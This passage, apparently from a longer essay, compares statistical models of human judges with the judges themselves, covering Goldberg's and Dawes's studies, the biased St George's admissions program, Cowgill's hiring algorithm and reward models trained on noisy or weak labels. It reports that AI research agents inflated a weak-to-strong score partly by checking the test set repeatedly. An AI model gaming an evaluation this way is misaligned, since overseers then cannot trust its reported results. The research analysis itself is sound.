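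*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting tournaments, where raters scored the explanations that forecasters gave for their predictions. The raters mostly favoured features associated with accuracy, and their scores rose most strongly with an explanation's reliance on facts. Even so, their ratings predicted accuracy less well than a composite score of such features. Accuracy kept rising with the composite score, but levelled off or even fell among the explanations that people rated highest.

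Some judges have weights worth copying. The best model of a judge in Goldberg's study had a validity of .43, compared with .34 for equal weights and .46 for a regression fitted to the diagnoses. Chance probably helped the best of the 29 models, but a gap of .09 across 861 patients is too large to dismiss. The average model, at .31, did worse than equal weights, and nobody could have identified the best model without the diagnoses.

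So if a model predicts better than its judge, that is poor evidence that it has captured subtle expertise. To support that claim, an analyst should show that the model also predicts better than equal weights on the same cues. Without a criterion, nobody can run this test, and equal weights are at least as reasonable a choice as weights inferred from the judge. Equal weights were more accurate in all five of Dawes's data sets, and they need no ratings from the judge.

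### When the weights do matter

Wainer thought that unequal weights are very rarely worthwhile if the only aim is prediction. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. The review describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually wrong, but they don't change from sample to sample because nobody estimates them. Regression weights are right on average but vary with the sample, though less as the sample grows.

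Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. Equal weights did better in the Illinois data, which had nine students per cue. With 78 patients per cue in Goldberg's data, regression did better by .12, so Wainer's claim is too strong for large samples. The rule is only rough, since equal weights were still ahead by .10 at Oregon, where fitting three weights to half of the 111 students gave about 18 cases per cue.

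Getting the sign of a weight wrong reduces validity far more than getting its size wrong. If two uncorrelated cues each have a validity of .30, their sum has a validity of .42. If someone mistakenly subtracts one from the other, the validity is zero. Wainer therefore advised leaving out any cue whose direction is unknown.

Equal weighting also gives weak cues as much influence as strong ones, so adding a weak cue can make predictions worse. In 1972 Dawes planned to study how weak a cue must be before adding it does harm, and the formula in his proof gives the answer for two cues. If the first has a validity of .50 and the second is uncorrelated with it, the second must have a validity above .21 to improve the sum. If they correlate .5, the second must have a validity above .37, because it repeats some of the information in the first.

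Leaving out a good cue lowers validity more than weighting it badly. Two unrelated cues with validities of .40 give a sum with a validity of .57. Giving one cue three times the weight of the other lowers this to .51, and dropping one lowers it to .40. Reweighting the remaining cues cannot make up for the loss.

Weighted sums also handle thresholds poorly, because they let strength on one cue offset weakness on another. If a job requires a minimum level of each of two abilities, a high score on one should not make up for failing the other. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who notices a disqualifying "red flag" could do better than a formula, but they think such cases are too rare to outweigh the mistakes experts make elsewhere.

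Measurement error also softens thresholds. Dawes and a colleague considered a case where a person succeeds only by exceeding a minimum on each of two abilities. If tests measured the abilities perfectly, the border between success and failure would have a sharp corner, which no weighted sum can reproduce. But tests are imperfect, so someone who scores just below one cut-off and far above the other is more likely to meet both minimums than someone who scores barely above both. The more error the tests contain, the closer the best border comes to the straight line that a weighted sum produces.

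### Predicting everyone or choosing the best

The scores from X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate much less if the cues correlate negatively. The scores correlate only .50 when the correlation between the cues is −.5, and not at all when it is −.8. McClelland's (1978) *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* argued that cues correlate negatively whenever someone chooses among good options. An admissions committee can easily choose between two applicants if one has both better test scores and better grades, but the choice is hard if one has better scores and the other has better grades. Once the clearly inferior options are gone, every gain on one cue comes with a loss on the other, so the cues correlate negatively even if they correlate positively among all applicants.

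McClelland estimated that in realistic problems with two cues, the correlation between the cues among the remaining options lies between −.7 and −1. At −.93, if the true weights are .75 and .25, the equal-weights score explains only about 12% of the variance in the options' real value. Dawes himself noted that selection makes cues negatively correlated among students already admitted.

Remus and Jenicke (1978), writing about Dawes and Corrigan's random and equal weights, objected that correlation as a measure of accuracy ignores the cost of particular mistakes. Dawes replied that schools need good rankings, and that for the diagnoses Remus and Jenicke had not proposed any actual costs, let alone costs under which the clinicians would have outperformed the models. He called this an argument from a vacuum, and said the same of people who were sure that better judges would have outperformed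 the models but never produced such judges.

Dawes's reply answers the argument that unspecified costs would favour the judges. It is a weaker defence of equal weights, because a school or a buyer cares about the top of the ranking, and a correlation covers the whole ranking. McClelland therefore measured the value of the option that a set of weights picks, as a share of the best available value. In one of his examples, the options lie on a quarter circle, so that the squares of their two scores add up to 1, and the true weights are again .75 and .25. The best option scores .95 and .32 and is worth .79. Equal weights pick the option that scores .71 on both, which is worth .71, or 90% of the maximum. Reversing the weights picks an option worth .47.

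The losses in such cases are moderate, and a little knowledge of the weights is enough to avoid most of them. If the true weight is .25, any estimate between .1 and .4 gives at least 95% of the maximum. McClelland also cites Newman's analysis of 24 cars, which the Automobile Club of Southern California had rated on 11 attributes. Under the club's weights, the best car scored 68 points, and the car picked by equal weights scored 59. Newman then ranked the attributes, giving the most important a weight of 11 and the least important a weight of 1, and this picked the same car as the club's weights.

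## What happens to the errors that judges share?

A model of the judges copies any error they share and applies it to every case. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned of this in a 1965 book on personnel decisions, which Goldberg quotes in his study of the clinicians. They were discussing a proposal to train a computer on an institution's past decisions about where to assign people, then let it make the assignments. They expected its decisions to be somewhat more valid than the institution's, because its standards and attention would not fluctuate. If it learned from several judges, it would also smooth out their individual quirks. But if the judges had "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", the computer would weight that information wrongly too.

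### Two panels with the same total error

Suppose two panels mark applicants whose true marks have a standard deviation of 5 points. Judges on the erratic panel mark everyone 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 around that average. Judges on the steady panel mark everyone 4 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 20 for both panels (4 + 16 for the erratic one and 16 + 4 for the steady one).

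Replacing each panel with a formula that applies its shared rule without noise cuts the mean squared error to 4 for the erratic panel but only to 16 for the steady one. A department that gave the same files to several judges would see more agreement on the steady panel, so it might well build its formula from that panel and end up with four times the squared error.

The effect of the remaining error depends on its form. Adding 4 points to every mark doesn't change the ranking, so it matters only to a department with a fixed pass mark, but giving a cue the wrong weight does change the ranking. Suppose half the applicants have warm letters, warmth is unrelated to quality, and the judges overrate these applicants by 2 or 4 points and underrate the others by the same amount. The squared errors are the same as before, but the validities are lower.

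| | Erratic panel | Steady panel |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 2 points | 4 points |
| Noise | 4 points | 2 points |
| Mean squared error of a judge | 20 | 20 |
| Mean squared error of a perfect model | 4 | 16 |
| Validity if every mark is too high: judge | .78 | .93 |
| Validity if every mark is too high: model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Validity if the error depends on the letters: judge | .75 | .75 |
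| Validity if the error depends on the letters: model | .93 | .78 |

When the error depends on the letters, the judges on the two panels rank applicants equally well. Modelling the judges removes most of the erratic panel's error but hardly any of the steady panel's.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to take over the first stage of student selection. Most of the selection happened at this stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three quarters of applicants from their written applications alone, and about 70% of those they interviewed got an offer.

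Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff treated applications. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate those choices, and kept adjusting the rules. In 1979 both the program and the assessors scored the applicants. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in their *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*, that the program reached a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as a rate of agreement. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

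The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Low scores were better, and a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, while being a woman added 3 on average. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes how he found out. In November 1986 he walked past an open office door and saw an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, it was 37. The applicant would have got an interview as a white man but not as a black woman. The 18-point difference matches the 15 for a name plus the 3 for sex.

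Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote the next day to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down.

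If most schools make the same mistake, a school can't discover it by comparing itself with the others. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what other schools were doing. The enrolment figures also didn't show what was happening at selection. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Clearing fills vacant places after the school-leaving exam results are out, so these students got in on their grades after missing out earlier. The Independent reported another study, which found that 18 of 27 medical schools had disadvantaged applicants from ethnic minorities, though the researchers regarded discrimination as a possible explanation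 and not a proven one.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system, and the high correlation supports them. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians' ratings correlated .77 on average with the formulas fitted to them, which left a good deal of noise for a formula to remove. At .90 or .95, the St George's panel was already following nearly the same rule as the program, so the program could save the school time but could hardly improve its decisions. The close match was evidence only that the program would make the same choices as the assessors, but the administrators took it as proof that the program could replace them.

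The case is strong evidence that a formula can copy a shared bias, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done as medical students. The later results of the clearing entrants, who had reached the school despite its first screening, could have helped to show whether the assessors were right to mark such applicants down.

### Learning from outcomes as well as choices

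A model can correct a shared error if it learns from what happened to the people the judges chose. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested this with an algorithm at a large company hiring software engineers. The algorithm's developers had trained it on four years of applications, with over a million variables describing each applicant's education, previous jobs, skills and choice of words. They left out names and, in general, demographic data. The algorithm predicted whether an applicant would receive a job offer, which required passing the company's human screeners and then interviews with its engineers.

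Over about a year, the algorithm scored around 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these 800 and left the other half to its usual screeners. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the database entries made it look as if a person had selected every candidate.

About half of the 800 would have got an interview anyway, and another fifth withdrew. The remaining 30% were people the algorithm selected but the screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those both had chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. Many had no referral, no previous experience or a degree from a less prestigious college. Cowgill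 also found that a simple regression on a few variables could recover 70% to 90% of the gain in productivity, so the screeners' main fault was weighting a few cues badly.

The results rest on few people. Thirty percent of about 400 automatic interviews is 120 candidates, and Cowgill's 37% pass rate for them gives about 44 extra offers. The direction of the result is still striking, because the algorithm outperformed the screeners whose decisions it had learned from. The developers had even counted applicants who never got an interview as failures, along with those who were interviewed and rejected.

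Cowgill explains how this can happen using a mathematical model of a recruiter who repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one from a group he favours and one from a group he doesn't. Suppose 60% of the disfavoured group would pass an interview, but only 30% of the favoured group. The recruiter usually picks the favoured applicant, but his mood varies and he sometimes picks the other. An algorithm trained on how many applicants from each group received offers always picks from the group with more offers, whereas a model of the recruiter, trained only on whom he picked, always picks from the group he usually chose.

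| Times the recruiter picks the disfavoured applicant, out of 100 | Offers to the disfavoured group | Offers to the favoured group | Pass rate: recruiter | Pass rate: algorithm trained on offers | Pass rate: model of the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | 42% | 60% | 30% |

If the recruiter always follows his preference, the algorithm copies it perfectly. If he departs from it 20 times in 100, the algorithm still picks the favoured group and does worse than he does, because it doesn't make the exceptions that improved his results. If he departs from it 40 times in 100, enough disfavoured applicants get offers for the algorithm to switch to them. The switch happens when he picks the disfavoured applicant in more than p₀/(p₀ + p₁) of the cases, where p₁ is the pass rate for the disfavoured group and p₀ is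 the pass rate for the favoured one. Here that threshold is a third.

The model of the recruiter never makes exceptions, so it does worse than the recruiter whenever he makes any, because his preference is wrong and the model always follows it. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, an earlier paper that contains only the theory, Cowgill (2019) calls the noisy decisions "inadvertent A/B tests", after the randomised trials that companies use to compare two versions of a product. An algorithm can learn from these decisions only if it has a record of their results.

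Correcting a shared error in this way therefore requires both outcome data and noise. Larger errors can be corrected with less noise. If the pass rates were 90% and 10%, the recruiter would have to pick the disfavoured applicant more than 10 times in 100, but if they were 50% and 45%, more than 47 times. The correction is also incomplete. If he picks the disfavoured applicant 40 times in 100, the algorithm's data contain 24 offers to disfavoured applicants and 18 to favoured ones, a ratio of 4 to 3, although the true ratio of the pass rates is 2 to 1. The two ratios would match only if he chose at random.

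The need for so much noise comes partly from poor records. If the company had recorded who was interviewed, the algorithm could have learned that disfavoured candidates passed more often, even if they got only 20 of every 100 interviews, because 12 of those 20 passed, compared with 24 of the 80 favoured candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail algorithm was trained on this kind of record, using defendants whom judges had released.

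Cowgill's argument also assumes that the exceptions are random. If the recruiter picked disfavoured applicants only when he noticed something impressive that was missing from the records, those applicants would be better than the rest of their group, and the algorithm would overrate the group. The outcome must also be reasonably fair. If the interviewers share the recruiter's prejudice and pass only 40% of the disfavoured candidates who deserve it, the group's recorded pass rate is 24%, below the favoured group's 30%, and the algorithm will prefer the favoured group even if the recruiter chooses at random. Cowgill proves that beyond a certain level of bias in the evaluations, no amount of noise in selection will help. His own criterion was partly such a judgment, because the company's engineers decided who passed. The later productivity figures are a useful check, although they rely on crude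 measures such as the number of lines of code a programmer added and deleted.

Organisations usually want experts to supply the examples that a model learns from, but experts tend to be more consistent than other people, and Cowgill cites research suggesting that they are also more biased towards their own area. Their decisions may therefore contain less of the noise that a model needs, and so fewer useful exceptions. St George's adopted Franglen's program because it closely fitted past decisions, but that is a poor reason to trust a model, since the fit is closest where the judges were most consistent and left the least to learn.

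### One formula in place of many judges

When one formula replaces many judges, errors stop cancelling across cases. Suppose 100 applicants from the same background each receive a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Some marks are too high and others too low, so the group's average will typically be off by about 0.4 points. If a formula scores each of them 4 points too low, the average is off by 4 points.

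Disagreement can't reveal an error that every judge makes, but a few judges often avoid an error that most of them share. Suppose nine of a school's ten readers take 10 points off applicants from a certain background, and the tenth takes off none. The school gives each file to one reader at random. Applicants from that background who deserve a mark 5 points above the cut-off get an interview only if the tenth reader sees their file, so one in ten of them gets an interview. A formula fitted to all the readers' marks takes off the average, 9 points, so none of them gets an interview.

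When the school loses the tenth reader, it also loses two sources of evidence. Someone comparing the readers' marks could have noticed the difference and asked about it, and the few applicants who got in would have shown how people like them did. A composite judge would have turned down the same applicants, but each new file would still have ten marks, one much higher than the rest. A formula, like a reward model that stands in for a group of labellers, gives a single score that doesn't show whether people would have disagreed about the case.

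The effect is larger if several institutions use the same formula. If someone applies to five schools, and each independently has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting them, the chance that all five will do so is about 3%. If all five use the same formula, and it has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting them, the chance that all five will do so is 50%.

Cowgill raises a related worry. Once an algorithm makes the choices, new data comes only from people it selected. In the example with 20 exceptions in 100, the algorithm would never pick the disfavoured group again, so later records would contain no evidence that 60% of that group could pass. This matters most if circumstances change, because a group that was once unlikely to pass may become likely to without anybody finding out.

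Keeping people in the process helps only if they judge independently. When Cowgill's screeners learned what the algorithm had recommended, they chose to defer to it. An organisation that wants to know where people disagree with a formula has to collect their judgments before they see the formula's.

Still, a formula is easier to examine than a person. Collier could see how race and sex affected the score by changing two entries on a screen. He could not have run that test on an assessor, who would have remembered the file. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because its program gave the commission concrete evidence of bias.

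But the program had been open to inspection for years. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans, the administrator, raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Lowry and Macpherson write that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains and that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about racial origin, because the share of minority students at a school means little without their share among applicants.

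Inspection also has limits that better staff could not overcome. Changing one entry shows whether the formula uses a cue, and for race and sex that was enough, because the law forbade using them. For a cue like the warmth of a letter, the test would show how much weight the formula gives it, but only outcomes can show how much it deserves. The weights don't show whether people would be better off without the formula, either. Cowgill found that an algorithm can count inexperience against candidates and still help inexperienced ones, if the screeners it replaces penalised inexperience more.

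An organisation can replace the lost variation by choosing a few cases at random. Cowgill notes that statisticians' methods for doing this yield much more information per experiment than the accidents of human mood do, although some people consider deliberate randomisation unethical. The loss can be small. If an algorithm prefers the group with a 60% pass rate, and the company still gives 5 of every 100 interviews to the group with a 30% pass rate, it loses 1.5 passes per 100 interviews. If the algorithm has the groups the wrong way round, the same 5 interviews gain 1.5 passes. After 1,000 interviews the company would then also have a record of 50 people whom the algorithm would have rejected. About 30 of them would have passed, compared with the 15 or fewer implied by the algorithm's choices.

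## Can a reward model be more accurate than the people whose comparisons trained it?

In principle, a reward model trained on enough comparisons can rank outputs better than any single labeller, if labellers' mistakes are independent and each choice is more likely to be right than wrong. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support this. But in most of them a random number generator or a weaker AI model produced the errors, and none compared a reward model with its own human labellers on questions with known answers.

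### From choices to scores

Once labellers have chosen between pairs of answers to the same prompts, the developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1.1 gives 75%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

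Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the average logistic loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 75 choose A. If the scores are equal, the average loss is .69. It falls to .56 when A is ahead by 1.1, but rises to .66 when A is ahead by 2.2, because the rule then gives the 25 choices of B a very low probability. The slope of the loss is σ(r(A) − r(B)) − .75, so the loss is lowest when the rule's probability for A equals the share of people who chose A.

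A reward model models its labellers as Goldberg's formulas modelled his clinicians, but on a very different scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of comparisons by human labellers.

| | Goldberg's model of a clinician | Reward model trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | One clinician's ratings of 861 patients | 8,677 comparisons, with three to five labellers for each |
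| Information | 11 test scores | The full text of the prompt and the answer |
| Weights | 11 | About 8 billion |
| Usual check on accuracy | The clinic's diagnosis | More choices by labellers |

A reward model pools the judgments of many labellers, so it resembles Goldberg's model of the composite judge more than his models of individual judges. It also learns which features of a text to use, so it can pick up patterns like the scatter in Goldberg's data without anyone coding them as cues.

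The same flexibility lets the network memorize individual labels. Goldberg had 78 patients for each weight, while the reward model has almost a million weights for each comparison. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a version that also predicts, on a seven-level scale, how strongly labellers prefer an answer. It predicted the exact level for 60% of its training comparisons but only 30% of new ones. When the network memorizes a label, increasing the score difference keeps reducing the loss, so the network can become almost certain about a pair on which labellers would split 75 to 25.

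### How a reward model can average out slips

Suppose that labellers have a settled preference about each pair, meaning the choice they would all make if they never slipped. Each label matches it 75% of the time, and the slips have nothing to do with each other or with what the answers contain. With enough labels for a pair, about 75% will favour the better answer, so the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by 1.1. The same is true of every pair. The reward model therefore ranks all of them correctly, although a quarter of the labels are wrong. (This assumes that each answer appears in only one pair. If answers appear in several, a single score per answer can't produce a difference of 1.1 every time, and a very uneven selection of pairs can put some answers in the wrong order.)

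In practice, each pair gets few labels. If each labeller is right 75% of the time and they make errors independently, the majority of three will be right 84% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. A reward model can do better by pooling labels across different pairs. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs one answer follows the user's instructions and the other doesn't, and that labellers choose the answer that follows them in about 750. The network can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to answers that follow instructions. It will then rank all 1,000 pairs correctly, including the 250 or so with a wrong label.

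*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) contains a mathematical version of this argument. Every pair of answers in a set is compared once, and each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the quality of the top-scoring answer approaches that of the best answer in the set, even though no pair is labeled twice.

As with a model of a judge, pooling comparisons doesn't remove mistakes that depend on a feature of the answers, such as their length, because the network can learn that feature too.

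### Why the usual accuracy figure can't show the gain

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it agrees with labels that they kept out of training. Those labels contain slips too. In the example, even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will agree with only 75% of them. One that ranks a share *a* of the pairs correctly will agree with

.75*a* + .25(1 − *a*) = .25 + .5*a*.

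| Pairs the reward model ranks correctly | Agreement with fresh labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 75%, the same as one labeller | 62.5% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 75% |

A reward model that is right 90% of the time may agree with labellers who are right 75% of the time on only 70% of comparisons, so a developer might wrongly think it is less accurate than they are. The fair comparison is with how often two labellers agree with each other, which is .75² + .25², or 62.5%, if their errors are independent. A reward model that agrees with labellers more often than they agree with one another has probably removed some of their noise.

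But the settled preference can be wrong. Suppose it is wrong for one pair in ten, perhaps because a confident tone hides a factual mistake. A reward model that reproduces settled preferences perfectly will be right about 90% of pairs, and a single labeller about 70% (.9 × .75 + .1 × .25). If the settled preference is wrong for four pairs in ten, the figures are 60% and 55%. The reward model agrees with 75% of fresh labels in both cases, so telling a good reward model from a poor one requires a criterion other than agreement with fresh labels, such as verified answers or expert judgments.

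Cleaning the test labels raises the ceiling on measured accuracy, but it also changes which pairs the test contains. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people labeled each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers averaged the three most similar labels for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

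Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from .489 for the raw labels to .878 for the final set. Choosing the three most similar labels out of five would raise agreement even if people had labelled at random, so the increase doesn't show that the labellers were reliable. Dropping the pairs people disagreed on also makes the remaining test easier.

### Training on corrupted labels

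Researchers can create a criterion by starting with labels they trust and corrupting some of them. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced between a quarter and all of the HelpSteer2 training labels with random ones drawn from the seven levels between −3 and 3. They then tested the resulting reward models on two uncorrupted public benchmarks.

A random label favors the right option three times in seven, the wrong option three times in seven, and neither one time in seven. The second column below uses these rates to show how many training labels still favored the right option, assuming that the original labels did.

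| Training labels replaced | Labels pointing the right or wrong way | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% right | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 86% right, 11% wrong | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 71% right, 21% wrong | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 57% right, 32% wrong | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% right, 43% wrong | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With three quarters of the labels replaced, only 57% of the training labels were correct, but the reward model still ranked 72% of the RewardBench pairs correctly. This suggests the network learned the pattern behind the labels. The 15-point gap doesn't measure how much more accurate the model was than its labels, because the benchmark pairs differ from the training pairs and many are easier.

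In theory, purely random errors should do no harm if there are enough labels, but 8,677 comparisons are evidently too few. The number needed rises steeply with the error rate. To be equally sure that answers with a given feature are better, an analyst would need about five times as many labels when 75% of them are random as when 50% are.

The benchmark scores are also imprecise. The reward model trained entirely on random labels still scored 67% on the reasoning part of RewardBench and 44% on the hard chat questions, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

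Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a milder kind of error, which they call systematic, by moving labels one level up or down. Accuracy barely changed, even when they moved every label (84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3%). They conclude that the method absorbs systematic bias. But they moved each label up or down at random, and a move of one level can turn a slight preference into no preference but can't reverse it. The experiment shows that the method tolerates small random errors, but it doesn't test what happens if labellers are all biased in the same direction.

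*Revisiting scaling laws* used many more labels, with a large reward model in place of people. The model scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers treated its scores as the answers' true quality. For each of 300,000 pairs, they drew a choice at random by the Bradley-Terry rule, which favors the better answer, and 33.6% of the choices went to the worse one. Smaller reward models trained on these choices then picked the answer they scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt.

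The quality of the answers the reward models picked kept rising as the number of training comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000. It rose roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase added less than the last. The same curve fitted the results from error-free labels slightly better. The researchers suggest that noise needs more samples to average out. The noise they used is also fairly harmless, because the rule that generates it makes most of its errors on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer makes little difference.

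Averaging cannot fix labels that are wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's choices contradicted the reward that defined success at the task 60% of the time in one robot-control dataset and 55% in another. A reward model fitted to such labels will tend to rank behaviour backwards. The paper treats the contradictions as noise, but people who guessed would be wrong only half the time. Unless the samples were small enough for chance to explain the excess, the labellers were probably judging the robots by something other than that reward.

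### Errors that depend on the answer

Slips may also be more likely for some answers than for others. Many products collect feedback on one answer at a time, such as a thumbs-up. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 30% of answers that deserve approval and a thumbs-up to 10% of those that don't. If an answer deserves approval 60% of the time when it appears, it will get a thumbs-up .6 × .7 + .4 × .1, or 46%, of the time. More feedback of the same kind would only bring the reward model's estimate closer to 46%, which wrongly implies that the answer is usually bad.

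If the two error rates are known, an analyst can reverse the calculation. In general,

observed share = (1 − μ − ν) × true share + ν,

where μ is the chance that users mark a good answer as bad, and ν the chance that they mark a bad one as good. In the example, .46 = .6 × true share + .1, so the true share is .6. But feedback alone generally doesn't reveal μ and ν, because a low share of approval could mean either bad answers or harsh users.

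In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of reliable labels to estimate the two rates for each answer, and then correct the training loss. In each of three test datasets, they set aside 5% of the training labels as reliable and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each reward model could predict. A negative value means that the model did worse than always predicting the average.

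| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −.19 | .38 | .65 |
| Correction with one error rate for all answers | .10 | .42 | .69 |
| Best method that uses no reliable labels | .29 | .46 | .77 |
| CleanRM | .34 | .48 | .80 |

Correcting for errors helped a great deal, but much less when the correction assumed the same error rate for every answer. The best method without reliable labels came close to CleanRM on all three datasets, so reliable labels added less than the overall improvement suggests.

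The better reward models also led to better language models when Pan and colleagues used them to train two models to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, one of the models scored .794 with CleanRM and .665 with ordinary reward training.

CleanRM's reliable labels, like the interview results in Cowgill's hiring experiment, can correct errors only if they are more accurate than the other labels. In these experiments, both the reliable labels and the test labels were the datasets' original labels. Any mistake the original labellers shared therefore counted as correct, so the results don't show whether the method would have fixed it.

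### Weak teachers and strong students

Unlike Goldberg's formulas, a reward model starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it may contain knowledge its labellers lack. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues tested how much this can help by having a small model supervise a large one, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their method. Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. They train a large model, the strong student, on labels that the teacher produces. Then they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

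PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Burns and colleagues used the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student model becomes more accurate than the teacher whose labels it was trained on. They measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how much of the gap in accuracy between the teacher and a copy of the student trained on correct labels the student closes. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR above zero means that the student is more accurate than its teacher.

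*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to reward models, using teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and students with 8 billion. The comparisons came from six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A teacher trained on half of a dataset's comparisons and then labelled the other half for the student, which trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

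On new pairs from the same dataset, the student agreed with the original labels more often than its teacher did in 9 of 12 cases. Its agreement rate ranged from 3.1 points below the teacher's to 4.9 points above, and averaged 1.2 points above. This average probably understates the real gain, because the test labels contain errors. If they were right 75% of the time, each point of real improvement would raise measured agreement by only half a point.

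The students' advantage was larger on datasets that neither model had seen. They did better than their teachers in 22 of 24 such tests, by 2.4 points on average. The teachers' labels didn't cover these datasets, so part of the advantage probably came from what the students had learned before training on any comparisons. Removing the teachers' noise may explain the rest, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

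Le and colleagues stress that success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on others. The student was on average 1.0 point below the ceiling on its own dataset but 6.4 points below it on the others. Most of the 6.4-point gap came from moving between datasets and would have appeared even if the student had trained on the original labels. The teacher's labels account for only about 1.2 points.

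In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods on comparisons of chat answers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of .23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached .97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods check the teacher's labels against the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of .78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of example, as CleanRM does for labellers, but without any correct labels. It compares the teacher's label with the choice the untrained student favours, and relies on the student's choice where the teacher seems unreliable. Another, with a PGR of .75, trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student groups similar texts.

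The .97 is probably too high for new problems, because the agents could check their test score as often as they liked, which made it easier to overfit to the test set. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with real production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which is within the margin of error. They think the model's initial preferences between answers, given without reasoning, were too weak a signal for correcting the labels.

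### People under time pressure

Random label flips are an idealisation. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied more realistic errors, made by small AI models and hurried people. They argue that such supervisors tend to make systematic mistakes, which come from failures of reasoning or from social biases.

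Developers usually train an AI system first on example answers and then on comparisons. Ye and colleagues had small models write example answers for mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions, then trained larger models on them. The larger models gave better answers than the small ones had written in all four pairings of task and models, though their answers were much worse than when they were trained on correct examples. The results at this stage match weak-to-strong generalization.

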